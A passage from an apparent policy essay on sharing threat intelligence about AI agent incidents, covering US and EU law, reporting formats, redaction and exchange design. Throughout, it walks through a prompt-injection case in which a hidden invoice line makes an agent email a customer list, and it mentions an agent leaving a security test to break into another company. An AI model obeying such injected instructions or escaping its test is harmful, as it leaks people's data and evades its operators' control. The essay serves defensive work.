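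**Trade secrets.** A system prompt, a filter's design or a harness's code may be valuable partly because competitors haven't seen it. Companies can lose trade secret protection if they don't take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Under the Act, giving an indicator to the federal government doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. That rule doesn't cover reports that companies send each other, so an industry exchange needs confidentiality agreements to protect trade secrets, as the Frontier Model Forum's members have. These agreements may not preserve privilege, because showing a lawyer's analysis to outsiders can waive it.

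**Customer contracts.** The vendor of an embedded agent has logs from hundreds of clients and has probably promised to keep their data confidential. The Act doesn't override contracts between companies. The vendor could argue that the ban on lawsuits over sharing still protects it, but that would mean a dispute with its own customers. It would be easier for new contracts to let the vendor share evidence of attacks, with limits on what it can pass on. The vendor has the best view of an attack across many clients, but without such a clause it may also be the party least free to describe it.

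**Personal data.** Ordinary indicators, such as file hashes, often contain no information about anyone except the attacker, but an agent trace can include an employee's emails, a customer list and anything else the agent read. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Checking an address or a hash takes moments, but somebody may have to read an entire trace.

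The Act deals with several of these risks in one place, which is an advantage over a set of private agreements. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) stresses that it applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law" and overrides conflicting state law. A company therefore doesn't have to check every privacy statute before warning others about a malicious address.

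### Is a misbehaving agent a cyber threat indicator?

These protections apply only if the information fits the Act's definitions. A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" certain features of a threat, such as a way of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, or the actual or potential harm from an incident.

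Nothing in the definition of a threat requires a human attacker, and the words "may result" and "potential harm" leave room for near misses. But the effort has to be unauthorised, and agents often cause trouble with access that somebody deliberately gave them. The text seems to sort the cases roughly as follows, though a court might disagree:

| Event | Does a report of it qualify? |
|---|---|
| A hidden line in an invoice makes an agent mail out the customer list | Yes, for the hidden line, the outside address and a description of the stolen data |
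| A mail filter stops the same message | Probably, because the attack was real and the harm was possible |
| An agent leaves a security test and breaks into another company | Probably, for the method and the damage; less clearly for the test's prompts and incentives |
| An agent looks for a way round a restriction, finds none and stops | Unclear; it depends on whether the search was itself an unauthorised effort |
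| An agent misreads a request and deletes files it had permission to delete | Probably not, because nobody defeated a control |

The Act therefore largely covers the break-in at Hugging Face, even though no person meant to attack the company. The details that would teach other developers most, such as the agents' incentives and the warnings OpenAI missed, explain the failure, but a lawyer could say they aren't "necessary" to describe the threat.

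The Act also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. If a developer bans someone for asking a chatbot forbidden questions, and no attack is expected, it may not be able to rely on the Act when it tells a competitor. Distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of another company's model, also fit the Act poorly, because they may take a great deal from the developer without breaking into anything.

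Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI". In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he still wanted Congress to update them, and gave distillation attacks as an example. The GAO's experts were less satisfied, and according to Bureaucracy Times, the GAO's report finds that threats specific to AI are difficult to report under the Act because it predates generative models.

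On this reading, the Act protects deployers quite well when they report an injected instruction, but offers much less protection to a developer explaining why its own model went wrong, which is the kind of report SAFE's supporters most want.

### A law that Congress renews for months at a time

The Act had a ten-year life and has been on short extensions since it ran out.

| Date | What happened |
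|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original Act expired |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | First lapse, during a government shutdown |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress extended the Act to January 30, 2026 |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Second lapse |
| February 3, 2026 | A spending law extended it to September 30 |
| September 2, 2026 | A stopgap spending law extended it to December 11 |

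Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* both confirm that Congress extended the Act without changing its substance. Wiley Rein describes the February extension as retroactive to the original expiry. That helps companies that shared information during the first gap, but they could not have been sure of it at the time.

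The best prospect for a long renewal has been the annual defence bill. The House version passed by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. Its Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk reports that the section would also add a definition of AI and update the government's sharing procedures. In November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the section in the final bill. A definition of AI would help with drafting, but it wouldn't by itself make an agent's mistake a cyber threat indicator.

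The Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a vote to start failed 50–46 in July. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran, so a dispute unrelated to the sharing law is holding it up. Separately, Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, refuses to support a long renewal of the law unless it also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He has blocked a ten-year extension without changes, which has supporters in both parties.

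By early December 2026 Congress had neither finished the defence bill nor extended the Act again. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that on December 1 there was still no agreement on funding the government after December 11. Another stopgap was the most likely outcome. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) says the White House had reportedly suggested March 31 as its end date, while some Democrats preferred February. Earlier stopgaps also extended the Act, so this one may too.

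If this Congress doesn't pass the defence bill before its term ends in January, the renewal will have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Paul will lose his chairmanship. That improves the chances of a long extension and might give Daniel the updated definitions he wants, but a company deciding this month whether to join an exchange can't count on either.

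During a lapse, the Act's protections don't cover anything a company shares, though the lapse doesn't make sharing illegal. An exchange could agree in advance what members will do on the first day of a lapse, for instance keep sending hashes and addresses but hold back full traces.

### ANCHOR-CI and the missing shield

In March 2025, the Trump administration removed another set of protections by abolishing the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). For nearly two decades, CIPAC had given operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems a private place to discuss weaknesses with the government and each other. Industry representatives say it also protected them from legal consequences, and Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes executives who could discuss incidents in a group without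 antitrust or regulatory exposure.

The Department of Homeland Security announced a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on June 30, 2026. It has councils for individual sectors, cross-sector problems, industries that span several sectors, and regions. CISA manages it and approves the members. It runs for two years at a time, and the department can renew it without limit.

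CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* explains that ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally makes such meetings public. The exemption keeps reporters and competitors out of the meetings but doesn't prevent lawsuits. It doesn't keep regulators out either, because the government side of each sector's council includes the agencies that oversee the industry.

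The design lacks the liability protections that operators associated with CIPAC. Errol Weiss, the security chief at Health-ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that the government must deal with the legal exposure that often stops companies from sharing information about sensitive incidents. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, which serves water utilities, called the design "concerning" without those protections and with such limited terms, though she hoped it would restore the old level of cooperation. BSA, a software trade group, praised the design for strengthening trust and speeding up the exchange of threat information.

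The 2015 Act fills part of the gap. While it remained in force, it would probably protect a hospital that told an ANCHOR-CI council about a malicious address. But if the hospital said that it had given its scheduling agent far too much access and did not know how to fix the problem, that would be more an admission than an indicator. Other hospitals could learn more from such an admission, but their lawyers would be more nervous about a colleague making one.

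### European limits

An exchange with European members must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to information about identifiable people. This can include an attacker's network address as well as the clerk's emails. A company needs a legal ground to share such data and may share only what the purpose requires. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

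The GDPR doesn't forbid sharing threat intelligence. Its preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest where the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". It should be easy to justify sending another company the address that received the stolen customer list, but much harder to justify sending the whole trace in case part of it turns out to be useful.

A shared list of banned accounts could amount to a record of suspected crimes, and the GDPR restricts who may process data about criminal offences. A European deployer that sent traces to an exchange in the United States would also need a valid arrangement for moving personal data there. The exchange could avoid some of these problems by having European members search their own logs for a pattern and report only whether they found it.

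European law is clearer than American law about near misses. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to ensure that organisations can voluntarily exchange information about threats, techniques and near misses. Under the directive, an organisation that voluntarily reports to the authorities must not face obligations it would not otherwise have had. But a near miss must threaten data or services, so strange behaviour by an agent might not count on its own. The directive also gives no general immunity from private lawsuits.

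### What organisations have done so far

The best test of the American approach is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which CISA and its participants exchange machine-readable indicators using the STIX and TAXII standards. Participants can receive indicators without contributing any, the same arrangement that leads each firm in the ten-firm example to wait for the others to share.

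The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) that the number of indicators shared through the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Participation was at its lowest since 2017. The 2015 Act's legal protections were in force throughout, so they were not enough to keep organisations sharing.

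The fall had causes other than free riding. Part of it came from one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving its data into AIS. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. A 93% fall in volume doesn't necessarily mean that value fell as much, since a thousand stale addresses may be worth less than one good description of a technique.

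GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) was more favourable about the Act as a whole, concluding that the policies and actions carried out under it had "positively contributed" to sharing between the government and others. The two findings are compatible, because much sharing happens through ISACs, private groups and personal contacts instead of AIS.

The first lapse seems to have had little effect on data sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* describes the effect as apparently limited. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. His members share under a contract and had built up the habit over years.

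This is weak evidence that the Act doesn't matter. The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second only a few days, and companies may have expected Congress to remedy them afterwards. Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more, though nobody can count the companies that considered joining and decided against it. Such discouragement is a serious problem for sharing intelligence about AI agents, because most of the deployers and tool providers that an exchange needs would be newcomers.

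The end of CIPAC appears to have done more harm. Several industry representatives told Cybersecurity Dive that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government once CIPAC's protections were gone. They wanted the protections restored, but they had lost the meetings too, so it is hard to say which loss mattered more. CyberScoop reports that Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress the liability protections had been critical to open dialogue.

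I think the difference is largely due to what people were sharing. A security team can send out a malicious address without admitting anything, and will probably keep doing so whether or not Congress renews the Act. Frank discussion of a company's own weaknesses is much easier to stop. Reports about agents contain both, but another company would need the frank part to learn whether its own agents might fail in the same way.

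### "Very little pushback"

This makes Nvidia's claim that SAFE had met "very little pushback" hard to interpret. The claim may well be accurate about the conversations Nvidia had, but the companies with the most to lose could have stayed away instead of objecting.

SAFE's members would have some legal protection, because the 2015 Act covers indicators that private companies send each other. They wouldn't have a safe harbour for the rest of a report, and anyone thinking of suing could read the public account. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in gives other developers a recent reason to worry, although it didn't arise from a report to SAFE.

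It would be better to protect the reports developers file than to give developers broad immunity. If a developer could escape all liability by filing a report, it would have less reason to prevent the next break-in, and the victim would pay for the damage. Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't use those analyses against them, but the patient's lawyer can still get the original medical records. A similar rule for AI agents would keep a developer's report to the exchange out of court but let a victim who sued obtain the developer's logs.

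A related bill in Congress, the ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in November 2026, would set up a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no regulatory powers, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. This protection would do little for a company that wanted to tell others about a near miss too small for the board to investigate.

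## Whether others can use what is shared

Suppose the shipping company's lawyers do let it report the poisoned invoice. A freight broker that receives the report can block the attacker's address within minutes. The broker will need longer to find out whether its own accounts agent would obey the hidden line, because that agent has a different model, different instructions and different tools.

### What fits existing channels

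Existing channels work well for evidence that a computer can search for or that somebody can cancel, but much less well for evidence of an agent's behaviour.

| Evidence | How to share it | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Address that received the customer list | Indicator in a STIX file | Search old mail logs, block the address |
| Malicious package or skill | Name, version and hash | Find and remove installed copies |
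| Stolen password or API key | Private message to whoever issued it | Revoke it, check what it opened |
| Hidden instruction in an invoice | Description of the technique, with a working example | Test its own agent |
| Why the agent obeyed | No settled format | Compare its own prompts, permissions and filters |

The CVE system is poorly suited to hidden instructions, because the same instruction may fool agents built on several models, with no update to fix any of them. The instruction may also work only some of the time, so Longpre and Appel recommend in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears. If the shipping company writes that its agent obeyed in 6 of 20 runs, the broker can work out how many tests to run.

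People can also disagree about whether something is a flaw at all. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on Ray, a program for running AI workloads across many machines. Ray accepted jobs without checking whether the sender was authorised. Security scans left this out because people disputed whether it was a feature or a vulnerability, and attackers used it to steal data and computing power for seven months. Agents will probably cause more such disputes, because people buy them to follow written instructions.

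It is still an open question whether AI flaws need their own disclosure rules, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors. The study found that 36% of the vendors had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. MITRE (2025), the American non-profit that operates the CVE system, planned to work with the system's AI specialists on reports that other people could verify and reproduce. That would help with flaws that have a clear owner, but the broker would still need a way to test for flaws that don't.

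### From agent trace to shared report

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda et al., 2026) reviewed 123 papers on threat intelligence and found only 16 about how organisations turn their own evidence into something they can share. The researchers also surveyed 18 practitioners who do this work at five organisations. Fifteen used scripts to analyse their logs, 13 did it by hand, and only three used language models. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on the main steps of this work.

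Those trials used evidence from malware and network break-ins, so the results may not apply to agents. But an analyst at the shipping company would need to take much the same steps.

She starts with a 340-entry trace of a morning's work on a dozen invoices and needs five entries: the clerk's request, the download of the invoice, the model input containing the hidden line, the call that opened the customer list, and the outgoing mail. Thirteen of the 18 practitioners said noisy logs made this kind of extraction difficult. In the trials, the models had to find 1,472 known indicators in 45 reports on malware. They found 25% to 31% of them, and 51% to 78% of what they listed was correct. A simple rule that listed everything the malware had created or changed found all the indicators, but only 41% of its list was correct.

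An agent trace poses an extra danger because it still contains the attacker's hidden instruction. A model summarising the trace might follow that instruction, so the analyst should use a model that can't send mail or open files.

She also saves the original invoice. If the instruction had been on a web page, the attacker could have changed the page before anyone looked. In a commentary for SC Media, the founders of AIUC, which insures AI agents, recommend keeping copies of any outside content an agent read.

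Next she describes the technique in terms that other companies use. MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer attacks. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 edition, which added attacks on agents. It also grades the evidence for each technique, starting with "feasible", meaning it has worked in a research setting. The analyst records an instruction hidden in a document, followed by theft through a tool the agent had permission to use. Ten of the practitioners found this matching difficult. In the trials, which used ATT&CK, Claude Opus 4.8 found 227 of the 254 techniques in the malware reports but also named 161 that the evidence didn't support.

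Then she removes private data, the most common worry, shared by 17 of the 18. She has to delete the clerk's email address but keep the attacker's, which is the most useful line in the report. Both look like ordinary addresses, and software that deletes every address would remove the attacker's too.

Vasan and colleagues planted 92 identifying details in four incident reports and asked models to remove them. When the instructions put privacy first, no model missed more than three, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 details that identified nobody. When the instructions put usefulness first, GPT-5.5 missed ten and Claude Opus 4.8 missed eight. GLM 5.2 missed three under both sets of instructions. A company can run GLM 5.2 on its own machines, so it can redact a trace without sending the original to another firm.

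Finally, she encodes the findings and the links between them as a STIX file. Seven practitioners had trouble converting reports into the formats that different channels require. The models all produced valid files, but they added 14 to 35 links that the findings didn't support, alongside 34 to 38 correct ones. Here, a wrong link could mark the innocent supplier's website as the attacker's, and a format check wouldn't catch the error, so the analyst has to check every link before she sends the file.

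### What redaction takes away

Suppose the hidden line said that Marta needed the customer list for the auditors, and the agent obeyed because its system prompt named Marta as finance director and told it to handle her requests quickly. If the analyst blacks out her name and withholds the system prompt, the broker receives a line that most agents would ignore.

The broker could then pass its own test while being just as vulnerable. If an agent obeys an instruction with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it never obeys in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Say the broker's agent would obey the original kind of attack, with its own finance director's name in it, 30% of the time, but the redacted version only 5% of the time. In ten runs:

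- with the original, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.7^10, or about 3%
- with the redacted version, it is 0.95^10, or about 60%

The broker needs 9 runs with the original and 59 with the redacted version to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Doing 59 runs is practical. But if redaction removes whatever made the attack work, the chance of failure on each run falls to zero, and the broker won't find the problem however many runs it does.

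A better method is to replace the private details with invented ones. The analyst could make up a finance director, use her name in both the hidden line and a sample system prompt, and check that the attack still works before sending it. The broker could then substitute its own names. This takes more work than redacting the details. Vasan and colleagues list the replacement of redacted values among the open research questions.

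Some details that recipients need can also identify the victim. Other shipping companies need to know that the attacker is targeting their industry, but in a small port the industry and the size of the firm may be enough to identify the victim. When Vasan and colleagues put usefulness first, GLM 5.2 removed one of ten such descriptive phrases and Claude Opus 4.8 removed five. They conclude that the company has to decide which details it is willing to reveal, since the models have no basis for doing so. The problem predates AI agents, and *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) argues that the context of a threat is often as important as the indicators and that privacy protection tends to remove that context.

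### One report for many recipients

The shipping company may need to tell the model's developer, the harness's developer, the supplier and its industry's sharing centre. Outside researchers may also have many organisations to notify when a flaw affects several models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that a researcher might want to notify a dozen and could spend a day or more filling in their forms.

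They helped to build FLARE-AI, an open-source system that prepares one report for all of them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, explain how it works:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
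2. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. FLARE-AI produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that other organisations' software can read and sort.
4. It suggests recipients. If the report names a particular model, for example, it selects that model's developer along with relevant coordinators and incident databases.
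5. The reporter downloads the file, sends it to the chosen recipients, or does both.

The design draws on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Most forms ask only for the model's name, but developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they also need to know the version and how the user reached the model. Claude, for instance, is available through a website, an interface for programmers and other companies' products.

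FLARE-AI was a demonstration when it launched on July 1, 2026, and delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Nobody had yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs. Its developers also postponed work on flaws that spread through a supply chain, such as from a base model to its modified versions. These flaws matter a great deal for agents, which depend on components from many companies.

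MITRE and the OECD have their own ways of describing AI incidents. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, which began in September 2024, circulates anonymised reports among trusted contributors and uses STIX as its basis. The OECD framework is broader and covers any harm or hazard involving AI, whether or not there is an attacker. Longpre and colleagues compared the forms:

| | MITRE ATLAS | OECD framework | FLARE-AI |
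|---|---|---|---|
| What it accepts | Incidents | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities |
| Compulsory fields | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Total fields | 53 | 29 | 17 to 30 |
| Lets the reporter stay anonymous | No | No | Yes |

A security team would find the OECD framework incomplete. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a commentary on the OECD's website that gives its authors' own views, describes a British traffic camera that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, which led officials to fine an unrelated driver. The framework can record the harm, but a security team would also ask how easily somebody could do this on purpose, how many people know the trick, and which other cameras use the same parts. The authors propose adding fields for these questions or creating a separate process for security incidents. For the invoice attack, the OECD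 form would record the stolen customer data but has no dedicated place to explain how the attacker got the agent to send it.

MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, ATLAS, can also help a recipient that can't reproduce an attack. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) matched incidents involving OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, to techniques in ATLAS and looked for those that attackers rely on. If many attacks depend on the agent sending data to an unfamiliar address, the broker can restrict that step without knowing which hidden instructions its model would follow. Three months later, MITRE added more techniques, case studies and a process for responding quickly to new threats (Cunningham, 2026).

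### How well threat feeds work

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of indicators. Most of the evidence about feeds predates the wide use of AI agents, and it is unfavourable. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) summarises earlier studies. One found little or no overlap between what two leading commercial vendors had published on the same 22 attackers. Another found that defenders used 7.7 providers on average to get enough coverage. Using more feeds also produced overwhelming numbers of false alarms.

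Low overlap between feeds suggests that each covers only a small part of the threat. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 malicious addresses and have 20 in common, so the first contains 2% of the second's addresses. If both were random samples from the same pool, the first would also contain about 2% of the pool, which would hold about 50,000 addresses. The estimate of 50,000 is probably too high, because vendors watch different customers and regions, so their lists overlap less than random samples would. Even so, a company that subscribes to one feed is likely to miss many malicious addresses. Low overlap is a good argument for pooling feeds, but it also means that a second source can rarely confirm a report.

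The amount of intelligence a contributor shares is a poor guide to how good that intelligence is. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) scored antivirus vendors on their contributions and found that some of those supplying the most indicators had quality scores close to zero. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) found a similar problem with YARA rules, which are patterns for recognising malicious files. It counted more than 8.4 million occurrences in 1,853 public collections, but the vast majority were duplicates, and many collections took a long time to adopt new rules.

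In the best recent test, *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) put traceable network addresses into program files, submitted the files to the security industry and watched where the addresses turned up. They found that 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared what they learned. When vendors did share, somebody nearly always acted to disrupt the threat, although slow vendors delayed the information by hours or days. This is more encouraging than the older studies because it suggests that sharing indicators such as network addresses leads to action, but it doesn't show that anybody could act on a description of an agent's behaviour.

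### False reports, attackers' readers and stolen pools

If companies act on nearly everything they receive, they will also act on mistakes and lies. Suppose a competitor of the invoice provider falsely reports that the provider's tool steals data, and 500 companies block the tool automatically. All 500 lose access to their invoices, and the provider may lose its customers before anyone checks the claim.

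Honest errors can do the same damage. Attackers often use ordinary administrative programs, and software that extracts indicators may list those programs as malicious. STIX lets the sender mark a program as either malware or a legitimate tool that an attacker misused. The three models in Vasan and colleagues' trials chose the correct label for 19 of 21 programs, but a recipient that blocks automatically would still act on the two wrong labels.

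An exchange could require confirmation from a second source before anyone blocks a tool. But the YARA duplicates show how one source can look like many, and a dishonest reporter could register several accounts, so the exchange would have to know where each report came from. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, proposes provenance records for threat intelligence, partly so that defenders can keep using intelligence from other countries when governments distrust foreign security companies. Such records would help to expose copied reports, but a false report signed by a real member would still need investigating.

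Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, set out design principles for an exchange in July 2026. The agenda draws on more than 20 experts, who ranked information sharing second in importance among the field's priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. That is a small group, and some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services. The main principles are to:

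- set clear rules on what members share and how recipients may use it
- give people access only to what they need
- protect the exchange itself as a high-value target
- put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness
- extend existing standards such as STIX and ATT&CK instead of inventing new ones

Limited access is meant to keep useful details from attackers. Security teams usually publish a weakness that attackers already know, and keep a little-known one secret until it is fixed. Waiting for a fix works badly for agents, because one may never come. The shipping company could publish a description of the technique and send the working example only to vetted members, but small deployers outside the exchange are least able to build their own test from a description. Secrecy may also achieve little, since researchers and enthusiasts already post many ways around models' safeguards on social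 media. I would publish a harmless test version early and restrict only details that make an attack much easier.

A stolen pool of reports could be worse than a published report, because it might contain thousands of working hidden instructions and the names of companies whose agents still follow them. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by keeping no central store of reports. But a report sent to a dozen organisations is then protected by a dozen different security systems, and nobody holds all the reports to look for patterns. An exchange that does keep a central store should separate the attacks from the victims' names, and delete test results once members have fixed the problem.

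### Reports in days, attacks in hours

Sharing reports faster leaves less time to check them, which makes false reports harder to avoid. Speed also matters a great deal for some attacks. No analyst could have finished the steps above during the six-hour credential theft, but the attacker who targeted about 30 AI companies took roughly four days. If those attempts were evenly spaced, a warning after 24 hours would have come before about 22 of them. A report after four business days, the deadline in the SAFE draft, would have come after all of them.

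An exchange could send two kinds of message. The first, sent automatically within minutes, could list addresses and hashes with little explanation. Recipients' blocks could expire after a day unless an analyst confirmed them, which would limit the damage from a false report. The second, sent within a week, could contain the redacted trace, a description of the technique and a working test.

The slower message is still useful if it arrives within a week, because attackers will keep hiding instructions in invoices for as long as agents obey them. Gekker and colleagues warn that a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months as models change, so a report that spends three months in legal review could be of little use. A report that arrives within days is too late for the companies in the first campaign, but the freight broker can still run the test, find that its agent obeys, and take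 away the agent's permission to email strangers before somebody sends a similar invoice.
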